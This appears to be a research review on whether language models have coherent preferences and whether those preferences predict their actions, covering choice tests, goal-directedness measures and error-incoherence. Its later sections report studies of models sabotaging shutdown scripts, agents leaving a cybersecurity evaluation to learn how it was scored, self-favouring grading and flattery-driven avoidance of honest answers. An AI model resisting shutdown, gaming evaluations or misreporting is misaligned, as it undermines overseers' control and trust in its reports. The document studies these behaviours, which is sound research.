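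A theory's predictive power may come more from its parameter values than from its formula. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, found that the formulas for expected utility, prospect theory and disappointment aversion exclude little conceivable behaviour, while parameter values from earlier studies exclude most of the rest. With those values and no fitting to the new data, expected utility kept 85 per cent of its fitted completeness, prospect theory 66 per cent and disappointment aversion 3 per cent. A forecaster may have no earlier estimates for a new kind of AI agent, and knowing that the agent fits one of these formulas would then rule out very little.

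### Testing language models

Testers usually make a language model answer with one of two labels, which hides cases where the model doesn't rank the two options. They could let it decline for a small penalty, as Dohmen and Gerasimou did. Where a developer makes the probabilities available, testers can also use the probability that the model gives each label as its first word. This replaces repeated trials, but it measures the model before it has reasoned. Rescaling the two probabilities to add up to 1 also discards answers such as "both" or "neither".

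The order of the options can affect a model's choices as much as their content. If a model always picks the first option, averaging over both orders makes it look indifferent, because it chooses each option half the time. Averaging can also create a ranking that the model never showed. Suppose a model chooses A over B, B over C and A over C 90, 90 and 40 per cent of the time in one order, and 40, 40 and 90 per cent of the time in the other. The choices in each order form a cycle, but the averages are all 65 per cent, which fits the ranking ABC. Wasson and colleagues therefore recommend testing the choices from each order separately before combining them. *Revealed Rationality* also suggests describing the same choice in several ways and counting any inconsistency between the answers as a violation.

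Testers must also decide which answers belong to one agent. A model told to act as a cautious accountant may have different preferences from the same model told to act as a gambler. If one role bought (0, 5) in the first GARP example and another bought (5, 0), each role could be consistent on its own. Economists face the same problem when they combine many people's purchases, because the test then checks whether those people share one utility function. Andrews suggests giving the model a fixed role for each batch of questions and testing consistency within that role.

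That is the right test for predicting an assistant that will always have the same instructions. To predict what a model will do in any role its users give it, we also need to test whether its choices agree across roles. If each question starts a new conversation, the model can't remember its earlier choices, so the test can't detect a rule that depends on them, such as Caprice.

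## What tests of language models have found

Most tests of language models check whether a single ranking of outcomes can explain a model's choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models using 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". Each prompt described two outcomes and asked which the model would prefer, and the model had to answer A or B.

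They presented the options in both orders, pooled the answers and fitted a utility function with noise. In their model each outcome has an average utility μ, but its utility varies from one answer to the next with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x, y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)]),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model picks the better outcome about 84 per cent of the time.

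A single utility function of this kind fitted a model's choices better the larger the model was. In the largest models, the probability of a cycle among three randomly chosen outcomes fell below 1 per cent, compared with 25 per cent if every choice were made by tossing a coin. These models therefore come close to ranking the outcomes consistently.

Larger models also chose more decisively. Mazeika and colleagues count this as a form of completeness, although forced choices can't reveal that a model doesn't rank two options if it always picks the same one.

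### Improving an option step by step

A utility function can fit a fixed set of outcomes and still mispredict choices between slightly altered versions of them. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes from the same set and had a language model write three worse and three better versions of each. Each outcome and its six variations formed a seven-step ladder, and 100 ladders remained after people and a second model checked them. The researchers compared every step with 30 fixed statements, asking about each pair 20 times.

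If a model prefers A to B, it should choose an improved A over B at least as often as it chose the original A. Each pairing of a ladder with a statement gives a curve of seven win rates, and the curve passes if it never falls. The table shows the share of each model's 3,000 curves that passed.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
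| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Larger models didn't consistently do better. GPT-5.4 Mini beat the full-sized GPT-5.4 in both columns, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.0 per cent without reasoning.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Most pairs drawn from 500 varied outcomes are far apart in value, while neighbouring steps on a ladder are close together. A model can therefore order the outcomes roughly correctly and still misplace close neighbours. Mazeika and colleagues also compared models of very different ability, whereas the three GPT-5.4 models belong to one generation.

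The pass rate is harsh in one respect, because one changed answer out of 20 can make a curve dip and fail. The models were much more consistent when comparing two steps of the same ladder, picking the better one 97.3 per cent of the time on average. On about 95 per cent of ladders, knowing an option's step also helped to predict choices that the researchers had held back.

The measure is lenient in that a flat curve passes. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate but the smallest share of curves with a statistically significant upward trend (58.0 per cent). Reasoning also raised the pass rates of all three GPT-5.4 models but made significant upward trends less common. Some of the apparent gain in coherence may therefore come from models responding less to the improvements.

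Ajayi and colleagues treat a reversal as a failure of transitivity, in which the model prefers A to B and the improved A to A, but B to the improved A. A preference gap could produce the same answers. Suppose a model always chooses a statement over the two lowest steps, always chooses the two highest steps over the statement, and has a gap between the statement and each of the three middle steps. If it makes an arbitrary but fixed choice for each middle step, eight patterns are possible, and four contain a reversal. If it chooses at random with equal odds each time it is asked, about 76 per cent of such curves will fail. A gap would also explain why models rank the steps correctly against each other but choose erratically between them and an unrelated statement.

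Sampling noise, the random variation between answers to identical questions, probably explains only a minority of the reversals. The researchers used the setting that makes a model give its most probable answer, and most win rates were close to 0 or 1. Noise could in principle have an even larger effect. If a model chose every step 95 per cent of the time and its answers were independent, only about 2 per cent of its curves would pass.

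The wording of a step could still change the outcome of a close decision. Researchers could check this by rewording each step without changing its meaning, then using the small-improvement test to distinguish near-indifference from a preference gap.

### Several rankings in one model

A model might also switch between rankings. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven open-weight models on four sets of 50 items. The models compared items in pairs, judging which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city was larger and which isotope had the longer half-life. Chawla and colleagues varied the wording, the order of the options and their labels.

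They first tested whether the choices fit a single ranking in which every option is equally noisy. Such a ranking implies strong stochastic transitivity, so they measured how far the choices fell short of that condition and compared the shortfall with that expected from sampling noise. They rejected the single ranking in nearly all cases, and the excess violations remained when they held the wording and order fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

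The test doesn't refute the model fitted by Mazeika and colleagues, which allows some outcomes to be noisier than others. Suppose three outcomes have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0. The first two have almost no noise, and the third has a standard deviation of 4. The first then beats the second almost every time but beats the third only 69 per cent of the time, which violates strong stochastic transitivity. But uneven noise of this kind can't produce a cycle of majority choices like the one involving the athlete.

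Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture model, in which each answer follows one of up to five rankings or, with some probability, is decided by a coin toss. They report an effective number of rankings, which is 2 for two equally common rankings and about 1.4 if one of them accounts for 90 per cent of answers. On the car dilemmas, this number ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The mixture usually predicted choices on held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains on the dilemmas and the half-lives.

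Some of the inferred rankings seem to reflect rival values. In people's answers to the same dilemmas, a ranking that protects children and pregnant women accounted for 59 per cent of choices, and one that protects people of high status accounted for 26 per cent. Gemma 4 31B's only ranking resembles the first. Other rankings look more like confusion. Two of DeepSeek-R1's rankings of cities by population put Denver third, but its most common ranking puts Denver 41st. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States.

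The mixture doesn't explain every violation, either. Gemma 4 31B violated strong stochastic transitivity on the car dilemmas more than noise would predict, even though the mixture gave it only one ranking. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that noise correlated between items could look like several rankings.

### Mixtures and incomplete preferences

If an agent with incomplete preferences tosses a coin whenever it can't rank two options, its choices between pairs can't distinguish it from an agent that draws one of several rankings at random, but choices among three options can. In the career example, the accountant's job scores 6 and 4 on the two utility functions, the musician's scores 4 and 6, and a third career, C, scores 4.5 on both. An agent that draws one of the functions at random will never choose C from all three, because each function gives one of the other careers a 6. An agent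 with incomplete preferences may choose C, since neither of the other careers beats it on both functions. It won't if it also considers tossing a coin between the other two, because that has an expected score of 5 on both functions.

Researchers could also ask several questions in one conversation. A model's first answer will help predict its second if the model draws a ranking once and keeps it, but not if it draws again each time or settles each gap separately. Researchers could also let the model decline to answer for a small fee, because an agent that has just drawn a complete ranking has no reason to pay, while an agent with a gap might.

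Wasson and colleagues found much less support for mixtures. They asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. The violations covered seven principles, such as physical care, fairness and loyalty, at six levels of severity. Each model compared every pair of principles at each level, in both orders, which gave 60 sets of 21 choices.

| Description of the choices | Sets that fit, out of 60 |
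|---|---|
| One ranking, followed at least half the time on every pair | 36 |
| One ranking, followed at least 90% of the time on every pair | 8 |
| A mixture of rankings | 13 |

In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's choices fit a single ranking. A model that chose between every pair by coin toss would do this in only about one set in 400, so the result is strong evidence of structure in the choices. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets fitting one ranking, 6 of them at the 90 per cent level.

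The two studies reach different conclusions about mixtures partly because they set different standards. Wasson and colleagues required the exact probabilities of a model's answers to fit a mixture perfectly, whereas Chawla and colleagues tested only whether a mixture predicts choices better than a single ranking does. A model that clearly ranks A first and C last can still fail the stricter test. Suppose it picks A over B and B over C 99.9 per cent of the time each, but A over C only 99.0 per cent of the time. The sum of the first two figures minus the third is 100.8 per cent, which is above the limit of 100 for a mixture.

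Pooling answers may also affect the results. Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixtures to answers from several wordings and both orders, so some of the inferred rankings may hold only for a particular wording or order. In Wasson and colleagues' data, no mixture fitted any of Gemini 2.5 Flash's 12 sets, but one did fit their average. For three other models, the ranking in the averaged data didn't match the ranking in any individual set.

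### Portfolios and gambles

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested several rationality conditions on the same choices. They asked twelve models to choose, without reasoning first, between portfolios described by their expected return and standard deviation. Some of the tests are weaker than their names suggest.

| Test | What a perfect score of 1 requires | Scores |
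|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answering with one of the labels on offer | 0.758 to 1 |
| Reflexivity | Choosing each label equally often when both portfolios are identical | 0 to 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | Favouring a portfolio with a higher expected return and less risk | 1 for all models |
| Continuity | Switching sides at some point as a portfolio changes in small steps | 1 for all models |
| Transitivity | Making the third choice that two earlier choices imply | 0.857 to 1 |
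| Irrelevant alternatives | Keeping the same odds between two portfolios when a plainly worse third one joins them | 0.122 to 0.920 |

The completeness test can't detect preference gaps. An agent that always took the higher return, and looked at risk only to break ties, would violate continuity but pass the continuity test. The monotonicity test differs from stochastic dominance, because a portfolio with a lower expected return and more risk may still offer a better chance of a huge gain, and a risk-seeking expected utility maximiser could reasonably choose it. The transitivity result is more informative, because random choices would score only about 0.5.

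Most models strongly favoured one label when the two portfolios were identical. This bias is harmless in itself, since either answer yields the same portfolio. Buchanan and Foster removed the effect from most of their other tests by averaging over both orders.

Gemma 4 31B had the lowest score for irrelevant alternatives, 0.122, which corresponds to roughly a 15-fold change in the odds. A model that chose one portfolio 60 per cent of the time would then choose it about 96 per cent of the time if the odds rose, or about 9 per cent if they fell.

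The score also penalises decisive models. An extra percentage point of expected return shifts Gemma 4's log odds about 38 times as much as those of Llama 3.1 8B, which scored highest. When the scores are converted into expected return, Llama was less stable than Gemma 4, since the third portfolio shifted Llama's comparison by roughly 4 percentage points and Gemma 4's by roughly 1.8.

Buchanan and Foster summarised each model's attitude to risk with the utility function

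V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation (both in per cent) and a higher β means more aversion to risk. All twelve models were risk-averse, with β between about 0.003 and 0.011. Suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 8 per cent and a standard deviation of 20, and another has 12 and 35. A model with β = 0.003 values them at 6.6 and 7.9, so it prefers the riskier one. A model with β = 0.011 values them at 2.9 and −3.1, so it prefers the safer one.

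They also trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two chosen values of β. For each training pair, they calculated the log odds that the target implied and adjusted the model to reduce the squared difference between those and its own log odds. On new pairs, the model trained towards 0.0001 had a β of 0.000087, and the one trained towards 0.0045 had a β of 0.00456. The paper reports that both targets fall within the 95 per cent confidence intervals, but they fall outside the intervals implied by its printed standard errors. These differences from the targets are too small to change many choices. Training also raised the reflexivity score from 0.836 to at least 0.987.

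These results concern choices between portfolios, and results differ for other gambles. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested models on von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. Across model families and sizes, models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that didn't.

Two of the four tests give little evidence about the models' own preferences, because the continuity and independence prompts told the model to maximise its monetary gain. The continuity test offered $20 or a gamble between $30 and $10, and checked that the model switched only once as the chance of $30 rose. One independence question offered a 67 per cent chance of $30 or a 67 per cent chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. The first gamble stochastically dominates the second, so an agent that weights outcomes by rank would also pass. A question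 like Allais's would be a better test of independence.

Without such an instruction and with reasoning switched on, Qwen3-4B chose between gambles and sure payments almost exactly by expected value. Buchanan and Foster found that the larger Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B were risk-averse without reasoning. Reasoning may explain the difference, since it lets a model calculate expected values. But the studies also used different models and described risk differently, so we can't attribute it to reasoning alone.

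Even with reasoning, Qwen3-4B was still inconsistent in some ways. It gave lower prices for selling objects than for buying them. If it acted on those prices, a trader could run a money pump on it by repeatedly buying an object from it and selling the object back at a higher price. It also required less compensation for longer delays, although Qwen3-8B did not.

### Preference gaps

None of these tests offered "I can't compare them" as an answer. Chawla and colleagues note that models often refuse to choose in difficult moral cases, but the researchers discarded any answer that didn't name one of the two options. Those refusals may be some of the best available evidence about preference gaps, although a model may also refuse because its developers trained it to avoid such questions.

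*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) examines a related ability, detecting when information about someone else's preferences is incomplete. It tests GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OSS-120B.

Suppose someone ranks four items, a, b, c and d, from best to worst. The ranking doesn't tell us whether they prefer a and d together or b and c together, because the first bundle contains both the best item and the worst. In almost every case of this kind, all four models answered anyway, choosing the bundle with the best item even when one bundle contained a single item and the other contained 20.

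In tests with single items, Claude and Gemini often ranked two items even though the stated preferences didn't connect them. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B made the opposite mistake, often calling two items incomparable when a chain of stated preferences connected them. Adding "not enough information" to a list of possible answers helped Gemini recognise cases the preferences didn't settle, but it made Claude choose that answer even when they did.

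These results suggest that a model acting for a user may fill gaps in the user's stated preferences without mentioning it. A forecaster could predict the model's choices only by knowing which rule it uses to fill those gaps. The results don't show whether the models have preference gaps of their own.

### Stated probabilities

Expected utility theory also requires coherent beliefs. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used de Finetti's theorem to test 15 models on forecasts of stock returns. They divided the next day's possible return into four ranges, which can form 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, and asked about each event in a separate conversation. They calculated the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked.

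In one case, a model gave probabilities of 40.00 and 38.33 per cent to two neighbouring ranges but 81.67 per cent to the two combined, so a bettor could make a guaranteed profit of about 1.1 cents per dollar.

GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent model, with an average guaranteed profit against it of 0.2 cents per dollar, so changing each probability by about 0.2 percentage points would typically have made its forecasts coherent. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, at about 20 cents. Some of the incoherence may come from ordinary variation between conversations, but rounding could account for at most 0.005 cents.

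The models differed much less in accuracy. Their Brier scores (the average squared error of their forecasts) ranged from 0.197 to 0.216. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

Coherence also fell when the events had more logical connections. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about two stocks separately and then added questions about both together, the guaranteed profit rose by about 0.24 cents per dollar. A forecaster can less safely assume that an agent's stated probabilities are consistent with each other when the agent has to consider more events together.

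### The conditions that hold best, and the effect of elicitation

The models are most reliable when one option is better in every respect that the question mentions. Their preferences rarely form cycles among clearly different options. They do much worse at ignoring labels, the order of options and irrelevant alternatives, and at keeping connected probabilities consistent. The evidence on completeness, continuity and von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom is too weak to rank them with the others.

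How researchers ask can matter as much as which condition they test. When Wasson and colleagues reversed the order of the two violations, the ranking or the pattern of violations changed in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one comparison, Grok 4.1 Fast ranked physical harm first among seven kinds of wrong before the reversal and sixth after it. To predict such a model's choices, a forecaster needs to know which order the model will see.

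Extra context also affected coherence. GPT-OSS-120B made more coherent forecasts when given a summary of how often past returns had fallen in each range, but less coherent ones when given instructions on how to make the forecast, the company's name or a relevant news headline. Andrews and Sarkar report that irrelevant details could make incoherence about ten times as large.

Reasoning usually helps, but it can also make a model respond more strongly to its instructions. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to act as if it were afraid, it almost never gambled, however good the odds. A forecaster who had tested the model only without that instruction would have predicted that it would follow expected value.

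## Whether coherent choices predict what agents do

A model can rank outcomes consistently when asked and still not act on that ranking when doing a task. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven language models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of people from different countries. They fitted a utility function to each model's choices, and on average these functions predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices.

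The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations. In each prompt, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's work won a competition. Each model did every task once for an outcome it had ranked high and once for one it had ranked low. A panel of other models, not told which outcome each piece was for, picked the better piece. Zhou and Ackerman also ran three comparisons that didn't depend on the model's own ranking.

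| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first piece won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea to do well, or no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or merely "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, or no outcome | 40.5% |

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the first result runs from 48.7 to 53.6 per cent, so any average effect is small. The other rows show that the models could vary the quality of their work and that the judges could tell the difference.

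One possible reason is that forced choices produce rankings of things a model doesn't care about. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, cite an experiment that added a neutral option to choices between saving people of different nationalities. GPT-4o took the neutral option every time. A model with no real preference between two nationalities has no reason to write a better essay for one of them.

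Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, found a stronger link between preferences and some kinds of behaviour. They measured how five frontier models ranked 72 possible recipients of donations, then tested the models in separate conversations. The models' advice on where a user should donate closely matched their rankings, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. The models also refused more often to give advice when the recipients ranked low.

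The link was much weaker for performance. In a reading test where correct answers supposedly earned money for a recipient, two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, and one did slightly worse. The better of the first two improved only from 88.9 to 89.5 per cent between its least and most preferred recipients. Slama and colleagues found no effect on longer tasks that required web research or solving hacking puzzles, but with only ten recipients per model, they could have missed a small effect.

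The near-perfect correlation is weak evidence about how models act, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are almost the same question. Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may suppress their preferences during tasks, or that the preferences are only learned associations. These explanations support different forecasts. If training suppresses the preferences, they could reappear in a model with weaker helpfulness training or when it is unclear what would be helpful.

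### Choices that models carry out

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models do the tasks they chose. When the models chose which of two questions to answer, the more capable ones made choices with fewer cycles (correlation −0.67). Part of this trend came from models that favoured the option in a certain position. Without the most biased models, the correlation was −0.60 for questions and only −0.25 for professional tasks.

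More capable models were also more inclined to pick the shorter version of a task when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. But Wang and colleagues stopped each professional task after 300 tokens, roughly a page of text, so that experiment shows which job a model will start but not how it will behave over a long one.

When the researchers gave the models free time to write, 84 per cent of the essays were contemplative, and many dealt with memory or attention. When the models also had web access and could run code, their behaviour diverged in ways that were not predictable from the essays. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

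*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits preferences to models' answers and uses them to predict play in the final round of each game, when the players no longer have to plan ahead. The most consistent errors were about how much money the model itself would earn. Errors about its partner's earnings and the environment varied with the game and the model.

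Preferences seem to matter more when the model has to decide how long to keep trying. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, told models to send bitcoin to a named recipient with a tool that always failed, and counted the attempts. Models made more attempts for recipients they said they liked, with a correlation of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With only about 15 recipients, the two lower figures are weak evidence. When Gemini could choose the recipient itself, it was still trying after 300 turns in 68 per cent of runs.

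Betley and colleagues also had coding agents grade answers that all came from one model but were labelled with different models' names. Claude Code gave higher marks to answers labelled Claude Opus 3 than to those labelled GPT-4o. OpenAI's Codex favoured the GPT-4o label over the Claude Opus 3 label on one of two data sets. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex.

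These results are compatible with Zhou and Ackerman's. Competition instructions require a model to write as well as it can, whatever the prize. A request to send money doesn't specify when to give up, and marking leaves room for judgement, so preferences can affect those results more. If this explanation is right, forecasters should expect preferences to mainly affect decisions that the instructions leave open.

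### Measuring goal-directedness

We can also look for goals in an agent's actions without asking it anything. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better we can predict behaviour by assuming a goal than by guessing at random. For a single decision with n possible actions, their measure is

MEG = max over β of E[log q_β(a)] − log(1/n),

where MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness, and q_β(a) is the probability that the Boltzmann formula gives to the agent's action a if the agent has the proposed goal. The average E covers the situations the agent faces and the actions it takes. We choose the β that predicts its behaviour best.

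In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best-fitting Boltzmann chooser does the same, so the first term is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or −0.50 with natural logarithms. Random guessing scores log 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moved towards the cheese would score the maximum, 0.69.

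The score builds up over repeated decisions. Ten typical moves by the first mouse are about seven times as probable under the cheese hypothesis as under random guessing. For the perfect mouse, the ratio is 1,024.

A mouse that always goes left scores 0 for pursuing cheese, since it finds the cheese only half the time, but it scores 0.69 if we suppose that it wants to be on the left. The triviality problem returns if we allow any goal, so MacDermott and colleagues limit the search to a chosen class of utility functions. The score measures how well a goal explains behaviour, and avoiding something counts as a goal. A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69, because β can be negative.

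A low score can also reflect a lack of ability. The first mouse may want cheese but see poorly, or it may see well but not care much about cheese. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates these cases by testing a model's abilities on subtasks, then checking whether the model uses them in the full task. Forecasters need this distinction because better tools would help the mouse if it sees poorly but make little difference if it doesn't care much about cheese.

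Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, instead measure a policy's goal-directedness by comparing the probability of getting it by optimising for a random reward function with the probability of getting it by picking a policy at random. In small artificial environments, policies that scored as more goal-directed stayed in place less and reached states with more exits, as the power-seeking theorems would suggest. But an algorithm calculated the best policy for each reward function, so the experiment provides little evidence about agents that acquire goals through training.

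### Are failures systematic or random?

An agent that pursues the wrong goal should fail in the same direction again and again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested how much of models' error fits this description. They gave models each question many times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's typical answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around the typical one. Error-incoherence is total variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistakes and 1 if its mistakes are all random.

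Error-incoherence rose with reasoning length in Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3, on tasks including science questions and coding. Harder questions usually take more reasoning, and *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't settle what the result means. Hägele and colleagues partly controlled for difficulty by comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were still more incoherent, though about equally accurate.

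Even so, a model may think longer because it is unsure, in which case the longer reasoning doesn't cause the incoherence. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. This suggests that forcing an agent to think longer won't by itself make its failures more random.

As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became less random on easy questions but stayed about as random or became more random on the hardest. Hägele and colleagues concluded that advanced AI may cause something like industrial accidents more often than it consistently pursues a wrong goal.

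Graham and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the ratio can rise simply because a model improves. For multiple-choice questions, the ratio is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's most common answer, divided by the number of wrong answers.

| Model | Question 1 | Question 2 | Departures from usual answer | Wrong answers | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
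| Small | 7 right, 3 wrong | Same wrong answer 10 times | 3 | 13 | 23% |
| Large | 9 right, 1 wrong | 9 right, 1 wrong | 2 | 2 | 100% |

The large model counts as completely incoherent by this ratio because its few remaining errors are random. That doesn't make it less consistent, since it changes its answer less often and makes far fewer mistakes.

Graham and colleagues tried four other measures on the same data, including how often two answers to one question disagree. All four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, even on the hardest fifth of the questions. This is good evidence against interpreting the original result to mean that models become less consistent as they get larger. It doesn't affect the result about reasoning length.

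*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that a model with almost no error could still count as highly incoherent, and that its incoherence would be no reassurance about its goals. Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the "Hot Mess" paper, replied that such a model would put us in a much better position, and that measured trends in the parts of the error should predict the behavior of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do.

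That reply is reasonable for mistakes on the task, but bias is measured against the task's target, which here was a correct answer or working code. An agent that wrote perfect code while waiting for a chance to copy itself elsewhere would show no error of either kind. Hägele and colleagues also accept that if developers reward the wrong thing, systematic error could dominate as models improve.

The four models or families that Hägele and colleagues compared for reasoning length all date from 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them. Graham and colleagues tested newer models, including Claude Fable 5, by asking 175 clear questions 20 times each. The 16 frontier models averaged the equivalent of only 1.06 incompatible positions per question. But most of them answered with little or no reasoning, so the results don't show how consistently they would act over a long task.

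### Keys, shutdown and rival explanations

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a small test of whether an agent collects things it doesn't need. GPT-OSS-20B had to reach a goal square in a grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. Without the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key.

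In another grid, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one passed a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grid without a key. This may reflect a tendency to collect resources, or the model may have taken the key's presence as a hint, since the instructions had explained what keys do and keys usually matter in games. Replacing the key with an object that has no usual purpose would help to separate these explanations.

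Tests of self-preservation face a similar problem. In an experiment described by Graham and colleagues, Schlatter and colleagues asked models to solve problems and also to allow themselves to be shut down. The models often sabotaged the shutdown script. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda later found that the sabotage largely stopped when the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority over the task. Much of the resistance therefore seems to come from conflicting instructions. These don't explain every case, because Grok 4 still occasionally resisted in Schlatter's experiment after a similar instruction.

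Further tests could separate the remaining explanations for resistance to shutdown. An agent that resists only to finish its work should stop resisting once the work is done. An agent playing a part, such as the rebellious computer of science fiction, should behave differently when given a different role. An agent that values its own survival should resist in both cases, and should accept worse performance on the task to keep running.

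Models may give stable answers about such situations that don't predict what they would do. Graham and colleagues asked models whether they would quietly gain computing power or influence, telling them in some prompts that this was a safety evaluation and in others that it was off the record. At least half of the frontier models took the same position throughout, but none had a real opportunity to gain either.

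### Other grounds for prediction

A forecaster can get some idea of what an agent will do from its training incentives, even if its preferences are incoherent. If training rewards high scores, for example, the forecaster might expect the agent to take an interest in how it is scored. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents that left a cybersecurity evaluation seemed to be trying mainly to learn how it was scored.

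But incentives don't explain everything a trained model does. Wang and colleagues found that more capable models avoid dull work more, even though developers profit from models that do it willingly. The models also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome, although training for honesty and helpfulness should discourage that. Wang and colleagues suspect that this behavior is left over from training on human approval, which rewarded flattery, so a forecaster would have had to know which incentive would have the stronger effect.

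A model's learned character may also help predict what it does. If that character is stable, it can be used to predict behavior in untested situations, just as we expect an honest person to return a wallet. Graham and colleagues examined models that other researchers had made misaligned through narrow training. One model, trained to write insecure code, gave five incompatible accounts of itself when asked 20 times who it was. Another, trained on harmless facts that together match Adolf Hitler's biography, was as likely to answer "Hitler" when the user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who the model was.

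Describing these models as having a villain's character would therefore lead to poor forecasts. In a few trials with models trained to give politically slanted answers about economics, mixing in an equal amount of ordinary data restored consistency. A forecaster can check for this problem by asking a model the same question repeatedly before relying on a description of its character.

The most direct way to predict an agent's behaviour is to extrapolate from what it has done in similar cases. This needs no theory of the agent's preferences, and it can detect habits that we would not predict from any utility function, such as moving towards useless keys. If an agent never resists shutdown in 1,000 independent trials, we can be 95 per cent confident that it resists in fewer than about 0.3 per cent of such cases. Over a million similar runs, that still allows for almost 3,000 incidents. The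 trials set no limit for situations unlike those tested, such as an agent's first real chance to gain great power.
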